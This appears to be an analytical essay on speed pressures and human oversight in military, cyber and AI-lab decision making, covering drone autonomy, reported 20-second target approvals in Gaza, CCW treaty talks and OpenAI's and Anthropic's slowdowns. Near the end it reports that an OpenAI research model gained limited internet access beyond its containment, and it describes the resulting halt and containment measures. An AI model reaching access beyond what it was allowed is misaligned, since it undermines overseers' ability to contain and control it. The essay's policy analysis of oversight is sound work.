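Altmann and Sauer give two reasons for making a drone autonomous: an enemy can disrupt or hijack its radio link, and even a working link delays its response. The war in Ukraine has made the first reason especially important, because both sides heavily jam each other's drones.

One solution is to let the pilot choose a target and have software steer the drone for the last stretch. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target has to fly itself for 20 seconds. It needs software because the pilot can no longer control it, not because the pilot reacts too slowly. Both sides also use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, so the pilot stays in control to the end. The fibre would help little if the pilot's reaction time were the problem.

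Reaction time matters more when the target can respond, as another drone can. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 50 metres a second each, and one needs half a second to exchange signals with its pilot. They come 50 metres closer in that time. An autonomous drone therefore has an advantage even if nobody is jamming signals.

Forces may make drones autonomous to withstand jamming or to react faster, and the reason affects what could slow adoption. A better control link removes the need for autonomy against jamming, but not the advantage of faster reactions. However, once engineers have built software to recognise and follow targets, a force can also use it to save time.

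Designers can make a weapon stop instead of carrying on alone when it loses contact with its operator, if its owner can accept losing the weapon or failing the mission. For example, SIPRI reports that Israel's Trophy protection system shuts down if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with its operator.

### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Some military AI recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why that person may have too little time to decide. The shortage is inherent if events set the deadline, as a missile's flight does, and induced if commanders press people to keep up with the machine.

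Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Unnamed Israeli sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that automation had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The system reportedly erred in about 10 percent of cases. Another source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently.

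If the sources are right, the people reviewing targets were formally in charge but could exercise little judgement. Amoroso and colleagues point out that the reviewers' incentives made this worse, because an officer may take the blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation but can blame the system after approving a bad one. People under time pressure also tend to rely on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing.

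The reviewers' deadline differed from a Phalanx crew's. One intelligence officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them in 200 hours, and thirty people could spend ten minutes on each in the same time. More reviewers or fewer targets would have allowed more careful decisions, so the volume of recommendations did not by itself force anyone to spend only 20 seconds on each.

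The problem is wider than Gaza. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the US military has reportedly used an AI model in its Maven Smart System to generate targets in Iran, and senators have asked the defence secretary about civilian casualties. AI may find targets faster, but some of the time saved has to go into checking them.

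### If people cannot keep up, should they step aside?

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that human control will break down in fast, intense wars. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, a September 2026 essay in the college's journal War Room, they compare officers to a television character who has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. Lucy falls behind and stuffs chocolates into her hat so that her supervisor will not notice.

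Suppose an AI system sends ten recommendations a minute, and an officer needs 30 seconds for each decision. The officer can handle two, so the backlog grows by eight a minute and reaches 480 after an hour. Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in ways that weaken their control:

- They may approve recommendations in bundles. An officer who approves five at a time keeps up, but has only six seconds to consider each.
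- They may defer to the machine and stop checking properly.
- They may change its settings without permission, for instance by letting it handle more decisions alone.

Hill and Gerras conclude that AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They do not welcome this, but they argue that a person who approves everything slows the force without making it safer.

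The Patriot shootings support their diagnosis better than their conclusion. Hawley agrees that people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, but he also found that the machine could not handle ambiguous situations reliably. Removing the crew would not have corrected the Tornado's classification or eliminated the false missile track. A force can also give people fewer decisions or limit where and when a machine may fire, as navies do with Phalanx.

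Whether it can safely do so depends on whether Hill and Gerras are right to assume that nobody can slow the conveyor belt. That assumption is realistic during a mass missile attack, but much less so for a list of thousands of people an army has chosen to pursue.

### When both sides react automatically

Altmann and Sauer worry more about what happens if both sides remove people from decisions to attack. If two swarms of armed drones face each other during a crisis, one side's software may mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and attack at once to avoid losing its own drones. The other side's software then responds to a real attack. Nobody can test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because rivals will not run joint trials of their weapons.

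In a civilian example from 2011, two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's, so both prices rose by about 27 percent each round. Starting at $100, the prices would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. Each rule was sensible enough on its own, but the combination was dangerous, as in Richardson's unstable arms race.

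One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in. An automatic pause in trading stopped the Flash Crash of 2010. Two hostile armies have no authority above them that could impose a pause, and their weapons might do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

Altmann and Sauer expect this kind of escalation only if both sides have such weapons, so it corresponds to k in the delegation game. There is little evidence for how large k is, because they reason from markets and false nuclear alarms rather than from clashes between automated forces.

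### A minimum of five seconds

In the same article, Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Systems that stop incoming rockets, shells and missiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when they had an urgent need.

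The five-second figure comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Studies of combat identification suggest that delays of about ten seconds in updating positions make it harder to tell friend from enemy. Five seconds is a compromise between these findings, though drivers are an imperfect model for officers who have to judge whether a target is lawful.

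Viteznik cites the Tornado as a case in which the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. That is 12 times the proposed five-second minimum, and the crew still made the wrong decision. The reported 20 seconds per target in Gaza would also meet the rule, at four times the minimum. Requiring five seconds might prevent a purely reflexive approval, but an officer could still lack necessary information or permission to disagree.

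The rivalry that the proposal is meant to restrain would also make the rule hard to keep. Viteznik accepts that a minimum adopted only by the United States would put it at a disadvantage if China or Russia let machines fire immediately. Commanders could then waive the rule, but they would be most likely to do so in the fights where the pressure for speed was greatest.

Even if every side obeyed the rule, they could still compete to detect targets sooner, because the five seconds begin only when the machine makes its recommendation. The rule would limit how far each side could shorten human review, but it would not by itself end the race.

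### Fast attacks and slow operations in cyberspace

Defenders of computer networks make a similar case for delegation, with lower stakes for each decision. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes individual actions from whole operations. AI can add little speed to actions such as scanning a network or downloading malicious software, which are already very fast. Some actions may become slower, because large AI models need more computing time than simple programs and attackers sometimes hold back to avoid detection.

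AI can save much more time on skilled work, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them or patches to fix them, than on the rest of an operation. Complete operations remain slow because people still have to agree on goals, weigh legal and political risks, and consult others whose wishes they may not know.

By 2026, attackers were often exploiting flaws much sooner after disclosure. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers and cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, measures the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. This average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection of one minute by 2028 is an extrapolation from a few years of rapid change.

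The article argues that having a person review each patch may now ensure that the defender loses. That depends on how long the other steps take. If an organisation needs 30 days to test and install a patch, removing a two-hour review barely helps against an attacker who arrives after one day. If software can do the rest in ten minutes and the attacker arrives after an hour, the review makes the patch too late. AI can find flaws faster than many software maintainers can fix them, so more reviewers and quicker testing may matter as much as delegating decisions to software.

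Automatic fixes also carry risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But unlike a missile strike, a bad patch can often be reversed or tried on a few machines first. Patching one's own network also does not threaten anyone else's. A system that automatically attacked a suspected intruder's network would be more dangerous, because it might hit the wrong party or provoke another automatic response.

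The article distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions and says human review is useful where the reviewer can catch real errors. It argues against having reviewers approve work they cannot check. When reviewers cannot check the work, it recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until they can, or else acknowledging that the machine is making the decisions and designing the safeguards for that.

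Lohn suspects that organisations may delegate their larger decisions more because they fear rivals delegating theirs than because AI improves. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they rest on reasoning rather than measurements. The Cipher Brief article suggests how this fear might work. It warns that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than America is, and "are not waiting for us to decide". Yet the AI systems it names as able to find software flaws come from two American companies, Anthropic and Google.

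## Attempts to slow rivals by agreement or voluntary restraint

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think that fear that the other side will cheat does not fully explain why arms control is scarce, because a state can show that it is keeping an agreement by allowing inspections. They argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how to attack.

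### How closely a rival has to look

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other rewards it for not arming. The reward ends if the second state detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. If the future matters about as much as the present, cheating does not pay as long as

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer, G is how much more a cheater gets by succeeding than by getting caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

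The table uses invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | Even certain detection is not enough |

The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only a little before its rival has a chance to react, which excludes cases where it could arm heavily first. Under that assumption, they prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

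Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, other governments could not be sure that the programmes had ended. Coe and Vaynman think this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 Iraq War.

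Between the world wars, disagreement over inspections made arms control difficult. France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which each navy's spies could count. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

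The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the problem important, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending less revealing inspections would have prevented.

### A weapon that changes with an update

According to Coe and Vaynman, a capability is harder to inspect safely if it is small, quick to deploy, similar to something the agreement allows, or close to other military secrets, so they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. The setting that lets a weapon fire without human approval has all four properties.

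An inspector who read enough of a weapon's software to confirm that a person must approve each shot might also learn how it identifies threats. Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles, for example, would help an enemy design a missile that did not match them. A state could therefore refuse inspection even if it had nothing to hide about who decides to fire.

A state could also change the software after an inspection. If it did so just before an attack, the chance that cheating succeeds before the rival can react would be close to 100 percent, well beyond the last row of the table. Coe and Vaynman's proof that inspection could always support a deal does not apply here, because it assumes the rival has time to respond.

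A state needs to develop and test an unsupervised mode before relying on it, and a rival might notice the tests. But the rival would get no such warning about weapons that already have both supervised and unsupervised modes, such as Patriot.

Rivals may do better to limit something they can see. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones at least 100 kilometres from their common border, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach it. That would give people time to decide how to respond, much as the INF Treaty did for leaders of nuclear states. The agreement would work best for large drones that need runways, since an army can hide small ones in a lorry.

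### Why states could ban blinding lasers

States have also banned a new weapon without setting up inspections. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of banning blinding laser weapons in 1986, but the United States resisted a ban for years. In September 1995 the Pentagon adopted its own policy against these weapons, and it soon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could have damaged eyes. A race was possible because the Chinese state company Norinco was already offering a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away.

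Several things made agreement easier than it would be for autonomous weapons:

- The weapon added little military power. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead.
- Armies could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident.
- Few armed forces had weapons designed to blind, and none depended on them, so no leader had to give up an important advantage.
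- The protocol does not ban possession, so there were no stockpiles to inspect. Widespread use would leave victims with injuries that doctors could recognise.

In the formula, G was small, so states needed little monitoring to deter cheating. The ban is therefore weak evidence that they would give up a weapon they expected to decide battles. It does show that the major powers can agree under the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any party block a decision.

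### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade, and most of them now want binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate from an expert group's draft in September 2025, and over 70 were ready a year later, before the November 2026 conference in Geneva. The group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

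Counts of the countries that support regulating autonomous weapons differ because they measure different things. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's worldwide count was 130, with only about a dozen states opposed (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

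The opponents of legally binding rules on autonomous weapons include states that make many of these weapons. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The 98 supporters of such rules could agree among themselves to hold back, but that would not slow a race between countries outside the agreement.

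China's position shows how much the scope of a ban depends on its definitions. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it described these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. An automated weapon with a human supervisor who could interrupt it would fall outside that definition, even if the supervisor had only a second to do so.

Some of the proposed bans would also not cover the fastest weapons. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control. A ban on targeting people would not affect Phalanx's defence against missiles, or a drone that attacks only other drones. Such a ban could protect civilians while still permitting automation where fast reactions are most needed. That might make it easier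 to agree on, but less effective at halting a speed race.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Geneva conference was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The main versions were:

1. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.
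2. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft by 2028. Most states at the conference initially backed a binding protocol on this timetable.
3. By Friday afternoon, negotiators were considering a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify how existing law applies.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
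5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

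The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might view it favorably or unfavorably.

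The new mandate is slightly stronger than the last one. In 2023 states asked their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But any of the convention's 128 parties can still block its adoption. If each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28 percent chance that all of them would accept it.

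Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after failing to get the bans they wanted there. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. By early 2026, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main rivals may create a norm against a weapon, but members that feel threatened by a country outside it may leave.

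### AI laboratories automate their own research

Laboratories that develop AI face a related problem, because they increasingly let AI make the decisions involved in building the next AI, such as which experiment to run, how to interpret the result and what to try next. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, nine for the experiment and analysis and one for a person to review the result. If AI cuts the nine days to one, each round takes two days, and a laboratory that skips the review can work twice as fast as one that keeps it.

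In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so a different method might give a different share. The estimate does not cover how often supervisors overruled Claude or whether they had enough time to do so.

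On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows wide concern among people who know the work, but it doesn't show that their employers would accept a slower pace.

Any agreement to limit AI would be hard to verify. A rival can identify large data centres by their size and electricity use, but it cannot easily tell from outside whether the computers are serving customers or developing a stronger model. Inspectors who could tell might learn trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. A limit on the number of AI chips would be easier to check than a limit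 on how much research AI may lead, but it would restrict civilian uses too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice slowed its own work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from the scores it receives. Axios reported the pause and the company's plan for new rules in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

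The second pause followed an accident. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, a period of 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made:

- Training of its most advanced models now takes place without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.
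- After an order to halt, a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds.
- Staff have to prepare a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough.
- OpenAI reviews each model before its staff may use it outside research, and again before release.

The halt system helps only if somebody understands the problem in time, which Knight Capital's staff did not do in 2012.

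The September pause shows that a leading laboratory can stop its most important work, fix a problem and start again. It also contradicts the strongest version of the claim that competition leaves firms no choice, since OpenAI stopped while its rivals were free to continue. A firm can learn from such a pause how quickly it can shut down its systems and what it loses by stopping.

But 11 days is a small loss for a firm that is months ahead of a rival, or one that expects to catch up soon afterwards. The pause cannot show whether OpenAI would stop for six months, or when a competitor was about to overtake it. It also cannot show how OpenAI would respond to a rival's pause, because OpenAI was reacting to a problem with its own model. Outsiders would also need to be able to check a longer pause, since a firm could stop its largest training run and continue less visible research. The formal models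 suggest that one firm's restraint will persuade rivals to slow down only if they can verify it.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their support for a slowdown suggests that the laboratories may be in an assurance game, though a company that intended to keep racing might also support one.

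In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would not rely on such promises. Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training. A laboratory with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

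The wait would delay the speedup in research from a new model and give people time to test the model first. Researchers could continue working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model doubled the pace of research, a laboratory that used the old one for 90 days would lose the equivalent of 45 days' work at the new pace.

A law would also bind all the American laboratories, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. But like an exchange's rules, it would apply only to those under its authority, not to a laboratory in China.

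David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. The term means companies shaping rules to serve their own interests, for instance by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is one of the leaders and testing requirements burden small firms more than large ones. But the wait would mainly affect firms that had just built a much stronger model. A company can also benefit from a rule that reduces danger, so its motive doesn't determine whether the rule would work. It is more useful to ask which firms the law would cover and who would decide when a model is "much stronger".

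### If foreign rivals do not wait

Amodei used to make the argument about foreign rivals himself. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he told Congress in July 2023 that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. Politicians and other companies have used the same argument against regulation in general. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

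In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri replies that dropping safeguards would give only a temporary lead. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads so quickly that a rival can catch up within months, while the danger from the missing safeguards may last much longer. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate, because clear requirements reduce uncertainty. Much of the research on this second point concerns environmental rules, so it is weak evidence about a compulsory wait meant to slow firms down.

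China has also kept some safeguards despite the race. In July 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, which suggests that it too wanted to help its companies compete. But it kept security assessments and a requirement for companies to register their algorithms. Abiri cautions that Beijing's motives are hard to establish because it debates policy mostly in private.

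The fast spread of knowledge weakens the case for dropping safeguards, but it also means the leader loses more of its lead by waiting. For example, a complete 90-day stop would erase a six-month lead if the follower repeated the leader's progress at twice the original pace. The leader would lose less if it kept working with its previous model, or if the follower relied mainly on copying the leader.

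A temporary lead may also be enough if automated research lets a laboratory turn a few months' advantage into a much larger one. Abiri's evidence comes from 2024 and early 2025, when the best Chinese models were catching up with the best American ones. Anthropic's estimate suggests that AI began leading much of its research only after February 2026, so the earlier data do not rule out longer leads now.
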